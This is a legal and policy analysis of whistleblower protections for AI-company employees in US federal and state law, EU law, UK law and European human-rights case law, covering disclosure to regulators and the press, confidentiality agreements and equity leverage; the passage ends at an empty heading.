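S. 1792 defines an "AI violation" in two ways. The first is any violation of federal law related to, or committed during, the development, deployment or use of AI. The second is any failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The second definition matters most to people worried about dangers that break no law, and it applies to hospitals and banks that use AI as well as to the companies that build it.

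Read strictly, the second definition covers reports of a poor response to a danger, not reports of the danger alone. An engineer who discovers a problem and tells a regulator the next day might struggle to show that the company had failed to respond. The engineer might still be protected if they reasonably believed that managers would do nothing, since the bill protects reasonable mistakes. S. 1792 does not require employees to go to their managers first, but this wording gives cautious employees a reason to do so.

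The bill separately protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a security lapse that could let someone acquire a state-of-the-art AI system by theft or other means. The employee doesn't have to show any danger to the public. This provision would probably have protected Leopold Aschenbrenner for sending OpenAI board members a memo about the risk of theft by foreign governments. It would not have protected him for sharing a different document with three outside researchers, which he said was the reason OpenAI gave for dismissing him.

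S. 1792 protects only a "lawful act". An employee who hacked into a colleague's account to collect evidence could lose protection even if the report was true. It is less clear whether breaking a confidentiality agreement would make an act unlawful, because that is normally a breach of contract and not a crime. Under the bill, no contract can waive or alter an employee's rights, so a company probably could not use such an agreement to punish an ordinary report to a regulator.

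Under the bill, an employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The bill borrows its procedure from an aviation-safety statute, which uses the "contributing factor" test that favours employees but gives them only 90 days to complain. The bill's much longer deadlines for going to court may not help someone who misses the 90-day deadline.

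Suppose an engineer who earned $300,000 a year wins after 18 months without work. The engineer would receive $900,000, twice the $450,000 in lost pay. If the company had also cancelled $2 million of vested shares, it is much less certain that the engineer would recover their value. Sayidali and colleagues think a court might read the bill broadly enough to cover the shares, or might decide that the value of private-company shares is too speculative. They want Congress to add a sentence that settles this.

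### Why a call to a reporter falls outside

S. 1792 protects employees who give information to officials, legislators, a supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to deal with the problem, and employees who start or assist an official investigation. Reporters are not among the listed recipients. The bill uses the open-ended word "includes" in defining artificial intelligence and the people it protects, but not in listing the recipients, so a court would have little room to add newspapers.

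An employee would have a weak argument that calling a reporter helped to initiate an investigation because the resulting news story led to it. The bill closely follows the wording of Sarbanes-Oxley, and the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument under that law in Tides v. Boeing.

SB 53 is even narrower, because it lists whom employees may tell and has no separate clause about assisting investigations. It is also unclear whether its term "a federal authority" includes an individual member of Congress, whom S. 1792 expressly allows employees to tell. This matters because a legislator can make information public when a regulator will not.

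California's legislators found in the Act that publishing employees' reports could put people at risk or make an incident harder to deal with. So they exempted the reports from the state's public-records law and told officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing them to other parts of government. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual summary containing only anonymised and aggregated information. Given these precautions, it would have been odd to protect an employee who gave the same report to a newspaper.

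Grassley's stated aim was to keep legislators informed. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he called whistleblowers "one of the best ways to ensure Congress keeps pace" with AI. Senators of both parties were probably also more willing to support a list of recipients borrowed from an existing law than a new right to talk to the press.

These are good reasons to limit what an employee may publish, but they don't justify excluding every conversation with a journalist. An employee could tell a journalist that a company had skipped a promised safety test without revealing anything dangerous. Neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 would protect that disclosure.

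### Critics who want wider coverage

Luskin argues in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that S. 1792 should also cover a company's failure to follow its own safety and security rules. Her example is OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024. The change would help employees who can see that a company has broken its rules but cannot yet show a substantial and specific danger. It might also discourage companies from writing strict rules, since each one would give staff another thing to report. Congress could reduce this problem by setting minimum rules, so that a company could not protect itself by promising very little.

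The change would have brought many of the concerns that AI employees have taken to the press in recent years within the bill's subject matter. Luskin says it would have protected those concerns, which is only half right, because employees would still have had to tell an official or a manager instead of a reporter.

AI companies rely on academics and other outsiders, often unpaid, to look for dangerous behaviour in their models. S. 1792 defines an employer as someone who pays a person for work, so an unpaid tester has no employer under the bill and no one to bring a claim against. Sayidali and colleagues point out that a company can suspend a tester's account or threaten to sue after an inconvenient finding. They accept that breaking the terms of service can be a fair reason to end a tester's access, but worry that companies will use the same terms to punish criticism. They note that the SEC's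 whistleblower programme has rewarded outsiders for years.

Outside testers would need a different remedy, because they have no job to return to and no lost pay to double. A court might order the company to restore their access, but the company would object to being forced to open its systems to someone it no longer trusted. Congress could more easily start by barring lawsuits against testers who report a danger to the government in good faith.

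SB 53 goes further than the federal bill on contracts. Under S. 1792, an employee's rights can't be waived. SB 53 also forbids a company to sign a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. This should help employees who are deciding whether to report and don't know that their agreement is unenforceable. But SB 53's civil penalties of up to $1 million apply only to its transparency rules, not to this ban.

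### The defence bill and the Great American AI Act

When Sen. Chuck Grassley introduced S. 1792, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), the Senate referred it to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Twenty-two groups later urged the committee's chairman to support the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley).

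In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence authorisation bill that Congress passes every year. In August, Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They praised the amendment for covering contractors, though S. 1792 already covered them. Negotiators from the two houses can still drop such an amendment from the final text. MeriTalk reported that the previous year's negotiators dropped a proposal to preempt state AI laws, even though President Trump and leading Republicans in Congress supported it.

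The Great American AI Act would have offered employees less. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it for comment as a discussion draft in June 2026, without formally introducing it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office describes remedies much like those in S. 1792, including double back pay, but only for employees and contractors who lawfully reported a violation of federal AI law.

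Bullock considers this a serious defect. He thinks the draft would have added little, because state law already protects reports of lawbreaking in California, where most of the relevant employees live. S. 1792, unlike the draft, would have protected an engineer who told a federal agency about a legal but dangerous release. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, described the draft as raising leading state whistleblower laws to national standards, but this isn't accurate for California, where SB 53 covers some legal dangers. SB 53 also requires companies to notify employees of their rights and provide an anonymous channel, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found neither duty in the draft.

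According to Bullock, Trahan's office had signalled that it might strengthen the whistleblower section. But in July, Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill developed from the draft. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists audits, incident reports and risk assessments among the bill's requirements and does not mention whistleblowers. None of the 22 definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) concerns whistleblowers either. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill in September as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

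### New York's appeal to AI workers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large AI developers to disclose their safety measures and quickly report safety incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum lists California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, a 2026 measure, as the state laws with whistleblower rules similar to the federal draft's, but it does not list RAISE. AI employees in New York will therefore depend mainly on Labor Law § 740, the state's general whistleblower statute.

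RAISE and § 740 should work together fairly well. Once RAISE is in force, a company that hides a safety incident will break state law, and its employees will be able to report this to a public body under § 740. Unlike SB 53, § 740 can also cover reports of dangers that are lawful and fall short of a catastrophe.

In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, issued an alert urging AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices to her office. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) reports that workers can do this anonymously through a secure website, and that the alert named no company or investigation. Her office is also interested in violations of other laws, including data security and hacking laws.

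Section 740 usually requires employees to try telling their employer first, so someone who answered this appeal by going straight to the attorney general could lose protection unless an exception applied. Anonymity reduces the risk of retaliation, but only while the company cannot work out who made the report.

### The new Congress and federal preemption

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control on 3 January 2027. Any bill the present Congress has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. S. 1792 should be easier to revive than most AI bills because its sponsors came equally from both parties, though Grassley will no longer chair the Judiciary Committee. The change of majority does not make protection for press disclosures much more likely. The bill's three Democratic sponsors accepted the same list of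 recipients as the Republicans, and a new version would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

Preemption could matter more to employees in California than the change of majority. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) would have blocked for three years any state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Its own transparency rules would have expired at the same time unless Congress renewed them. Bullock warned that no existing preemption law used the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could be sure how courts would read it. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also want a single national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting.

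General statutes such as § 1102.5 and § 740 would probably survive, because the draft exempted laws of general applicability. SB 53's whistleblower section is harder to classify because it regulates how companies treat employees, which is not obviously model development, but applies only to companies that develop the most advanced models. Even if that section survived, employees could lose one of its two grounds for reporting if Congress replaced the state's transparency rules, since there would be no state violation left to report. If the section did not survive and Congress protected only reports of lawbreaking, safety researchers in California would lose their current protection for telling the attorney general about a catastrophic risk that breaks no law.

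## European and British laws that protect going public under conditions

Employees in the European Union and Britain can talk to a newspaper and still have a legal claim if their employer punishes them for it. Usually they must have told someone else first, or have had a good reason not to. These laws put a last-resort rule into practice, and some AI staff can already use them because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and several US companies have offices in EU cities.

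### Article 15 of the Whistleblower Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, required member states to write a minimum level of protection into national law by 17 December 2021. Under Article 15, someone who discloses information publicly can qualify for protection in two ways.

One way to qualify for protection is to report first and go public only if nobody takes "appropriate action" in time. The employee must report to the responsible national authority. An internal report is optional and is not enough on its own, however badly the company handles it. A company has seven days to acknowledge an internal report and then three months to give feedback. An authority also has three months, or six in justified cases.

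An engineer who reports straight to the authority could therefore go public after about three months. One who waits for the company's answer first could wait more than nine months if the authority is then slow to respond. An AI company may well release a new model in less time.

These deadlines help determine when a process has failed, which principle 4 of the 2024 letter left open. Three months of silence is a failure. The answer is less clear if the authority replies in the second month that it has looked into the matter and sees no problem. It has given feedback on time, but the employee may reasonably think that doing nothing was not appropriate action, and a court might disagree with the employee.

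The other way is to go public directly. The employee needs reasonable grounds to believe at least one of the following:

- The breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because there is an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
- A report to the authority would carry a risk of retaliation.
- The authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively because of the particular circumstances, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the company.

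An engineer who only worries that a manager would bury the report should go to the authority, not a newspaper. It is also doubtful that an authority's general shortage of AI experts would count as a "particular" circumstance. The danger condition looks more useful for AI. If a company is about to publish a dangerous model's weights, the damage would be irreversible because nobody can recall the copies.

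The Directive defines public disclosure as making information available in the public domain, so it may not protect an employee who briefs a journalist in confidence. That employee has not reported to an authority and, if the journalist publishes nothing, has arguably not made a public disclosure either. Some countries avoid this problem with their own freedom of expression rules, which Article 15 leaves in place for people who go directly to the press. Sweden is the usual example, because its constitution protects many people who give information to journalists for publication.

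### Breaches, trade secrets and proof

The Directive covers breaches of EU law in listed areas, which include product safety, public health, consumer protection, and the security of networks and personal data. Member states may extend the list. A "breach" can be conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly violating it. The Directive also covers breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to, so an employee can warn people before a release. But it does not cover a danger that none of the listed rules addresses, however serious.

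The Directive protects trade secrets much less than California law does, where § 1102.5 exempts employers who act against staff for revealing them. Under the Directive, an employee who meets the conditions is not liable for disclosing a trade secret or breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

The main limit on what an employee may publish is therefore the word "necessary". An engineer might need to publish a test result to show that a company had misled a regulator, but would struggle to explain why the public also needed the source code. National rules on classified information still apply. The Directive has no separate rule for other dangerous information, so the necessity test would also have to prevent employees from publishing a working method of attack.

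Employees are not liable for how they obtained the information either, unless obtaining it was a crime in itself, such as hacking.

If someone shows that they made a disclosure and then suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had justified grounds. Former employees, contractors, volunteers and job applicants are also protected, and they cannot waive this protection by contract. A pretraining researcher who had already resigned, as Jacob Coxon had, would be protected, but probably not under California's SB 53. Member states must penalise people who knowingly disclose false information, to deter malicious accusations.

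### The AI Act and the AI Office's reporting tool

Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, applies the same Directive to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the people who report them (the text is reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*). According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, this protection did not apply automatically until 2 August 2026. Before then, employees had to be reporting a breach of another law listed in the Directive to be protected.

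Amendments to the EU's AI Act entered into force just before that date, on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The main changes described in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) concern high-risk systems, new prohibited practices, bias detection and the powers of the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. None of these is about whistleblowers, so the August date appears to stand.

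The amendments do matter indirectly, because they postpone many duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to 2027 and 2028. A company cannot breach a duty that does not yet apply, so an employee who sees a badly tested hiring system may have no breach of the AI Act to disclose.

Staff who work on the most capable general-purpose models are better placed, because the AI Act already requires the developers of these models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including serious risks to public health and safety. The European Commission began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August, as it announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A company that released a model knowing that it gave effective help with biological weapons might break no law in most of the United States, but it would probably infringe the AI Act.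 The Directive's restriction to breaches of law is therefore less of a problem for warnings about advanced AI than it first appears.

The reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the example of an employee who reports inadequate cybersecurity for a model with systemic risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner said he had warned OpenAI's board about a similar problem. But he worked in California, and according to the site, the EU's whistleblower protection covers people whose professional relationship is governed by EU law.

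Article 15 of the Directive should also apply to infringements of the AI Act. Although Article 87 mentions only "reporting", which the Directive usually distinguishes from public disclosure, the Directive defines a "reporting person" as someone who does either. A bigger practical difficulty is that the Directive works through national statutes. According to the same site, countries have transposed the option of going public differently, often restricting it to a last resort. An employee in Dublin and a colleague in Paris would each need to check their own country's law, including whether it yet covers the AI Act.

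The AI Office also takes confidential reports online through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. People with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of other AI systems that the office supervises, can use it and stay anonymous. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, they can write in any official EU language and attach documents, while members of the public have a separate complaints tool that does not allow anonymity. The AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days, to say within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

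The tool may also affect when an employee can go to the press. The Directive protects people who report to EU bodies under the same conditions as those who report to national authorities. If the AI Office did nothing for three months, or six in an exceptional case, an employee could argue that Article 15 allowed public disclosure. No court seems to have ruled on this.

### Sections 43B, 43G and 43H in Britain

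Britain has protected some disclosures to the press since 1999. The rules are in the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, as amended by the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, and apply in England, Wales and Scotland.

Under section 43B, a worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. One of these is past, present or likely future danger to anyone's health or safety. The danger need not break any law, and it can be outside the UK. The Act has no threshold like SB 53's 50 deaths or serious injuries, so a warning that a chatbot is endangering one child could qualify.

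The word "likely" could exclude warnings about less probable disasters. In Kraus v Penna (2003), a case about a possible breach of a legal obligation, the Employment Appeal Tribunal read "likely" to mean more probable than not. An engineer who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% does not think it likely in that sense. The engineer could answer that people are endangered as soon as someone exposes them to a serious risk, even if they will probably escape harm. That seems to be the more natural reading of "endangered", but a tribunal might not accept it.

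Workers can report such dangers to their employer, or to a regulator on an official list of "prescribed persons". Section 43G covers wider disclosure, including to journalists. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and must not be acting for personal gain. At least one of three conditions must also hold:

1. The worker reasonably believes that the employer will punish them if they report internally or to a prescribed person.
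2. There is no prescribed person for the problem, and the worker reasonably believes that the employer is likely to conceal or destroy evidence.
3. The worker has already disclosed substantially the same information to the employer or a prescribed person.

Finally, the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. The tribunal considers who received the information, how serious the problem is, whether it is continuing, and what the employer or regulator did about any earlier report. It also considers whether the disclosure broke a duty of confidentiality that the employer owed to someone else, such as a customer.

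This is easier to satisfy than Article 15 in two ways. A British worker who has told only a manager can go to the press, while the EU's report-first route would require them to try an authority too, and there is no fixed waiting period. It is also harder in one way, because a worker who meets one of the three conditions can still lose if a tribunal thinks they should have waited longer or spoken to someone else.

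Section 43H sets fewer conditions for disclosing an "exceptionally serious" failure. The worker doesn't need to have reported it before, and doesn't need to fear retaliation or expect a cover-up. They must still believe the information is substantially true, not act for personal gain, and behave reasonably, particularly in choosing whom to tell. The Act does not define "exceptionally serious". A model that could help someone cause mass deaths would surely qualify if the evidence were good, but a rushed safety test might not.

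Section 43G can protect people in practice. Josie Stewart, a Foreign Office official, spoke anonymously to the BBC about the evacuation of Kabul in 2021 and passed on internal emails. A BBC journalist accidentally exposed her identity, and she lost her security clearance and then her job. In February 2025, about three years after the leak, an employment tribunal accepted that going to the national broadcaster had been reasonable and held that her dismissal was unfair.

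The British Act may also protect workers who speak to outside evaluators better than most US statutes do. If an employer has authorised a procedure for telling someone outside the company, a worker who uses it is treated as having told the employer. An engineer who told an invited evaluator such as METR about a danger could rely on this, though the company might reply, as OpenAI did about its dismissed researchers, that the engineer had not followed the procedure.

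Under section 43J, a contract term is void if it would prevent a protected disclosure. But a disclosure does not qualify if making it is a crime, for example under the Official Secrets Acts.

### British reform proposals

The UK government is considering changes to these rules. In July 2025 it published an independent review, *Understanding the effectiveness of the whistleblowing framework in Great Britain*. That November the minister responsible, Dearden, told Parliament that the framework "may not be operating as effectively as intended", though the review had made no formal recommendations (*Disclosure of Information*, 2025).

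Parliament has so far changed little that would affect AI staff. In April 2026 it added sexual harassment to the list in section 43B, according to the UK government's *Strengthening protections for whistleblowers factsheet*.

A broader consultation opened on 12 October 2026 and closes on 8 January 2027. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing* (2026) asks for views on options for reforming the framework and on a plan for the Serious Fraud Office to reward people who report economic crime. These rewards would help an AI employee with evidence of fraud, but not one worried about a weapon.

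### Guja, Halet and the European Court of Human Rights

All EU members and the UK are also parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 10 protects freedom of expression. Unlike the First Amendment, Article 10 can help private-sector employees dismissed for what they say, because the European Court of Human Rights holds states responsible for how their courts treat such dismissals. In Heinisch v. Germany (2011), the court ruled for a nurse whose care-home employer had dismissed her after she filed a criminal complaint accusing it of fraud.

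The European Court of Human Rights set out its test for whistleblowers in Guja v. Moldova (2008). Iacob Guja, who ran the press office of Moldova's chief prosecutor, gave a newspaper two letters. One showed a senior politician pressing prosecutors over a case against police officers accused of mistreating detainees. The prosecutor's office dismissed him, and the Court found that this violated Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression.

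Fifteen years later, the Court applied the test to an employee of a private company. Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg. In 2012, after a television programme exposed how the firm helped multinationals reduce their taxes, he gave the programme's journalist sixteen documents, mostly tax returns. PwC dismissed him, and a Luxembourg court fined him €1,000. In Halet v. Luxembourg (2023), the Court's Grand Chamber ruled in his favour by twelve votes to five.

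The table shows how the Court's six criteria worked out in the two cases.

| Criterion | Guja | Halet |
|---|---|---|
| Were there other channels? | Moldova had no effective procedure for reporting the problem | Internal reporting would have been pointless because the practices were legal and part of PwC's normal business |
| Was the information of public interest? | Yes, political pressure on prosecutors | Yes, the taxation of multinationals, even though the debate had already begun |
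| Was it authentic? | Yes | Yes |
| How much harm did it do? | Some damage to confidence in the prosecutor's office | Damage to PwC's reputation and to its clients' confidentiality |
| Did the person act in good faith? | Yes | Yes |
| How severe was the penalty? | Dismissal | Dismissal and a criminal conviction |

Halet's case matters for AI because the tax arrangements he disclosed were lawful. The Court accepted that a disclosure can serve the public interest if it concerns conduct that is legal but reprehensible, or if it contributes to a debate about possible harm to the public. It gives such disclosures less weight than evidence of lawbreaking. An employee with documents about a lawful but dangerous release could therefore invoke Article 10 where the Whistleblower Directive does not apply.

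The Court also considered harm to other people, as well as to the employer. Harm to others would count heavily against anyone who published instructions for an attack, whether or not those instructions were a trade secret.

A person can take a case to the Court in Strasbourg only after going through the national courts, and winning in Strasbourg may not secure their job. Moldova reinstated Guja after the 2008 judgment but dismissed him again within weeks. The Court ruled in his favour a second time in 2018.

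### How often employees use these laws

Nobody seems to publish figures on how often employees go public under Article 15 or sections 43G and 43H, or how often they then win their cases. The Directive provides for member states to count the reports that authorities receive and the investigations that follow, but not public disclosures. In Britain, the government can require prescribed persons to publish annual reports on the disclosures they receive, but no one has a similar duty to count disclosures to journalists.

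General whistleblowing figures are a poor substitute for data on workers who go public. Hodge (2026), in *UK experts divided over sudden rise in whistleblower reports*, describes a massive rise in British tribunal claims by whistleblowers. Experts don't know whether the cause is better protection, worse management or AI tools that make complaints quicker to write. The figures also don't show whom the workers had told. Transparency International's *Whistleblower protection in 2026* (2026) finds that people who expose corruption still face retaliation, even though about 150 countries give them some legal protection.

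These laws have protected particular people, such as Stewart and Halet, but there is little evidence that they have made employees in general more willing to speak or safer when they do. There is equally little evidence for the fear that they lead to widespread leaks of trade secrets. Such leaks would probably have been noticed by now, since Europe has had the Directive for several years and Britain has had its Act for more than 25.

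### Predicting the result of a balancing test

The main criticism of the British and Strasbourg rules is that employees must decide what to do before anyone can say whether the law will protect them. The "reasonable in all the circumstances" test and the six criteria that judges weigh let them treat unusual cases fairly, but are hard to apply in advance. BDBF's *Government publishes outcome of whistleblowing law review highlighting areas for future reform* reports that participants in the British review often considered even basic terms such as "reasonable belief" and "public interest" subjective and vague.

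Halet's case is good evidence for the criticism. The Luxembourg courts convicted him because they thought his documents added too little new information. Yet they eventually accepted that Antoine Deltour, a former colleague who had leaked similar documents to the same journalist, was a whistleblower. In 2021 a smaller chamber of the Strasbourg court upheld their view of Halet by five votes to two, but the Grand Chamber later reversed the result. It took Halet more than ten years to find out that his disclosure was protected, and experienced judges disagreed about it throughout.

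Article 15 is more predictable because an employee can count three months on a calendar, but this only helps someone who can wait. An employee who thinks the danger is imminent has less certainty, because they have to rely on "reasonable grounds", which a court will assess later.

Advice before going public can reduce the uncertainty. The Directive requires member states to provide free, independent advice, and it lets them offer a certificate that a person qualifies for protection. In France, an independent public official called the Defender of Rights can give an opinion on whether someone is a whistleblower, but has up to six months to do so. An opinion could help an engineer who is worried about a company's general practices, but would be of little use to one who learns that a dangerous model will be released within days.

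## Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets

A law that stops a company from dismissing an employee does not necessarily stop the company from suing them. Under the European and British rules, an employee who meets the conditions for going public is protected from dismissal and can also ignore a contract that forbids the disclosure. The United States treats dismissal and lawsuits separately. A company there can sue a current or former employee for breaking a confidentiality agreement or for revealing a trade secret, and the employee needs a defence to each claim. After OpenAI released past employees from its non-disparagement terms in 2024, Jacob Hilton, who signed the right-to-warn letter, wrote that staff might still fear being "fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

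### What the agreements forbid

A confidentiality agreement (NDA) restricts the disclosure of nonpublic information, while a non-disparagement clause restricts criticism. A former engineer who calls the company reckless, citing only its published reports, would breach a non-disparagement clause but not an NDA. If the engineer adds that managers cut a safety test from six weeks to one, and the company has never announced this, the engineer has probably breached the NDA as well.

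Companies have a good reason to require some kind of NDA, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and an NDA is one of the cheapest steps. WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived a trade-secret lawsuit because a confidentiality clause in an employment agreement could be a sufficient step. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* adds that this holds at least at the start of a case, before either side has presented evidence. Protecting trade secrets does not justify a ban on criticism based on public facts.

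NDAs usually cover far more than trade secrets. A typical one forbids an employee to reveal any internal matter, including a rushed test or an ignored warning. LawAI points out that companies with no wish to silence whistleblowers may still adopt very broad terms as a precaution, and that few people turn down a job because of the agreements they have to sign. The law article *Confidentiality and Whistleblowing* argues that companies have used these agreements and trade-secret law aggressively, and that courts have generally supported them.

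### The public-policy defence

US courts normally enforce contracts, but they can refuse if enforcement would harm an important public policy. A judge weighs the company's interest in the employee's silence against the harm that silence would do. An employee who broke an NDA to report a crime to the police has a strong case under this test.

Most of the successful cases involve investigations and lawsuits. Adams Drafting's *Whistleblowers and Confidentiality Agreements* cites a 2002 decision about the technology company JDS Uniphase, in which a federal court in California said that NDAs could not stop former employees from assisting a securities-fraud investigation. But the court limited this to information unrelated to trade secrets or other confidential business information.

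Employees who speak to the public have done much worse. Garfield's law article on contracts of silence cites a 1996 survey of the case law by Sandra Baron and colleagues. They found no reported case of a court refusing to enforce an NDA specifically because the employer had no legitimate interest in suppressing information of public concern. That survey is 30 years old, but a recent case suggests that courts have changed little.

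### UL v. Callington

Joshua Callington was an auditor at UL, a company that checks whether businesses and their suppliers meet social standards, including rules against child labour. He started as a contractor in 2017, joined the staff in 2019 and carried out more than 120 audits. In both roles, he agreed not to disclose UL's confidential information without written permission.

In September 2023 Callington contacted a journalist at the New York Times. That December the newspaper named him as a source in an article about auditors who had failed to detect migrant child labour. Arnold & Porter's *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025) reports that UL investigated and found he had transferred more than 76,000 documents to his own possession and online storage, and had shared an unknown number of them with the newspaper. UL dismissed him and sued him for breach of contract, misappropriation of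 trade secrets, breach of his duty of loyalty, and conversion (wrongfully taking someone's property).

Callington asked a federal court in Illinois to throw out the suit under the law of Oregon, his home state. Oregon has a strong law against lawsuits meant to silence public speech, according to *Oregon*, a guide from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. In August 2025 Judge Andrea Wood agreed that he had spoken about a matter of public interest, but she did not accept that being a whistleblower protected him from liability for disclosing the documents. She accepted that people who give confidential information to a government authority may have some protection, but held that the laws protecting such reports did not establish a public policy in favour of giving the same information to a newspaper.

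This was one trial judge's ruling on an early motion, so it does not bind other courts and did not settle how much, if anything, Callington owed. The facts were also bad for him, because the case involved 76,000 documents, far more than a newspaper article would need. But the judge's reasoning depended on who received the information, not how much there was, so an employee who gave a journalist a single page could face the same ruling.

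When Congress or a state legislature leaves the press off a whistleblower statute's list of recipients, the statute does not protect employees who go to the press from dismissal. If other judges follow Judge Wood's ruling, the omission also weakens the employee's defence to a contract claim, because judges look to those statutes to decide what public policy is. A statute that protected some press disclosures would therefore help employees against both dismissal and contract claims, even if it did not mention NDAs.

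Companies do not always sue employees who break confidentiality agreements. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes Christopher Wylie as one of the few technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking his NDAs. In 2018 he told the press how his former employer, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles, and several federal inquiries followed. A company may decide not to sue because a lawsuit keeps an embarrassing story in the news and lets the employee's lawyers demand internal documents, but an employee deciding whether to speak cannot count on that decision.

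### Shares as leverage

A company that sues under an NDA has to prove the breach and, to collect damages, normally has to prove its losses too. This can be hard if the loss is damage to its reputation from a true warning. The company can more easily punish an employee who holds its shares, because it can act against the shares first and leave the employee to sue.

This matters in AI because, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, shares make up a large part of pay at many leading companies, and staff often depend on company-run sales to cash them in. OpenAI's exit agreements are the best-known use of this leverage.

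Suppose a former engineer has $3 million in company shares and $100,000 in savings. If the company excludes the engineer from its next two share sales, the engineer still owns the shares but may be unable to pay a lawyer, and the shares could fall in value before the next chance to sell them. A law against clawing back equity would not clearly cover this, since the company has taken nothing back. To remove this leverage, lawmakers would also need to forbid companies from excluding people from share sales because of a protected disclosure.

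### Making an agreement unenforceable or illegal

Lawmakers can make a silencing agreement unenforceable, so that an employee who breaks it wins if the company sues. S. 1792, the federal AI whistleblower bill, does this by barring waivers of rights. Lawmakers can also make it an offence to impose such an agreement, so that a regulator can fine the company even if every employee has kept quiet.

The best-known example of the second approach is SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted under the Dodd-Frank Act. Under the rule, titled *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, nobody may "take any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule makes an exception for some information that lawyers obtain while representing clients.

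The SEC first used the rule against a company's NDA in 2015. KBR, an engineering company, had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement saying they could be disciplined for discussing the matter without permission. Holland & Knight's *Overblown?* (2022) notes that nobody alleged the statement had stopped any particular employee from contacting the SEC. KBR nevertheless settled and changed the wording. It paid $130,000, according to *Rule 21F-17 Violations* by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the firm that represented the whistleblower.

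The advantage of this approach is that the company has to fix the contract before anyone needs to test it. If an agreement is merely unenforceable, the company loses little by leaving it in place, since most people who sign it will assume it binds them.

Enforcement has been uneven, though. The SEC brought a record 11 cases for impeding whistleblowers in the 2024 financial year, and had brought 32 in total by November 2024. Arnold & Porter put the total at 34 in December 2025. The two counts may use slightly different definitions, but they suggest that the SEC slowed down considerably after its record year. The SEC imposed the largest penalty in these cases, $18 million, on J.P. Morgan's securities business over agreements with its customers, not its staff.

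Some lawyers also doubt that the SEC had the authority to adopt the rule. National Law Review's *Still More on Whether the SEC Exceeded Its Authority* (2024) found one federal decision in New York that rejected this objection. Other judges may be more receptive to it now that the Supreme Court has told them not to defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. An AI law could avoid the problem by putting the prohibition in the statute itself, as California did in SB 53.

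Rule 21F-17 helped the anonymous OpenAI staff who complained to the SEC in 2024, but it would not help anyone who wants to speak to a journalist, because it covers only communications with the SEC about securities violations. A company can comply by adding a sentence that lets staff contact government agencies, and still forbid all contact with the press. After the Callington ruling, Arnold & Porter advised companies to check that their agreements did roughly this.

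Congress has occasionally gone further. The Speak Out Act of 2022 made NDAs and non-disparagement clauses unenforceable in disputes about sexual harassment or assault if the employee signed before the dispute arose. The Act applies whether the employee tells a regulator or a newspaper, although companies can still protect their trade secrets. This is a useful precedent for AI because Congress based the protection on what the employee discloses instead of listing who could hear it.

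### The chilling effect

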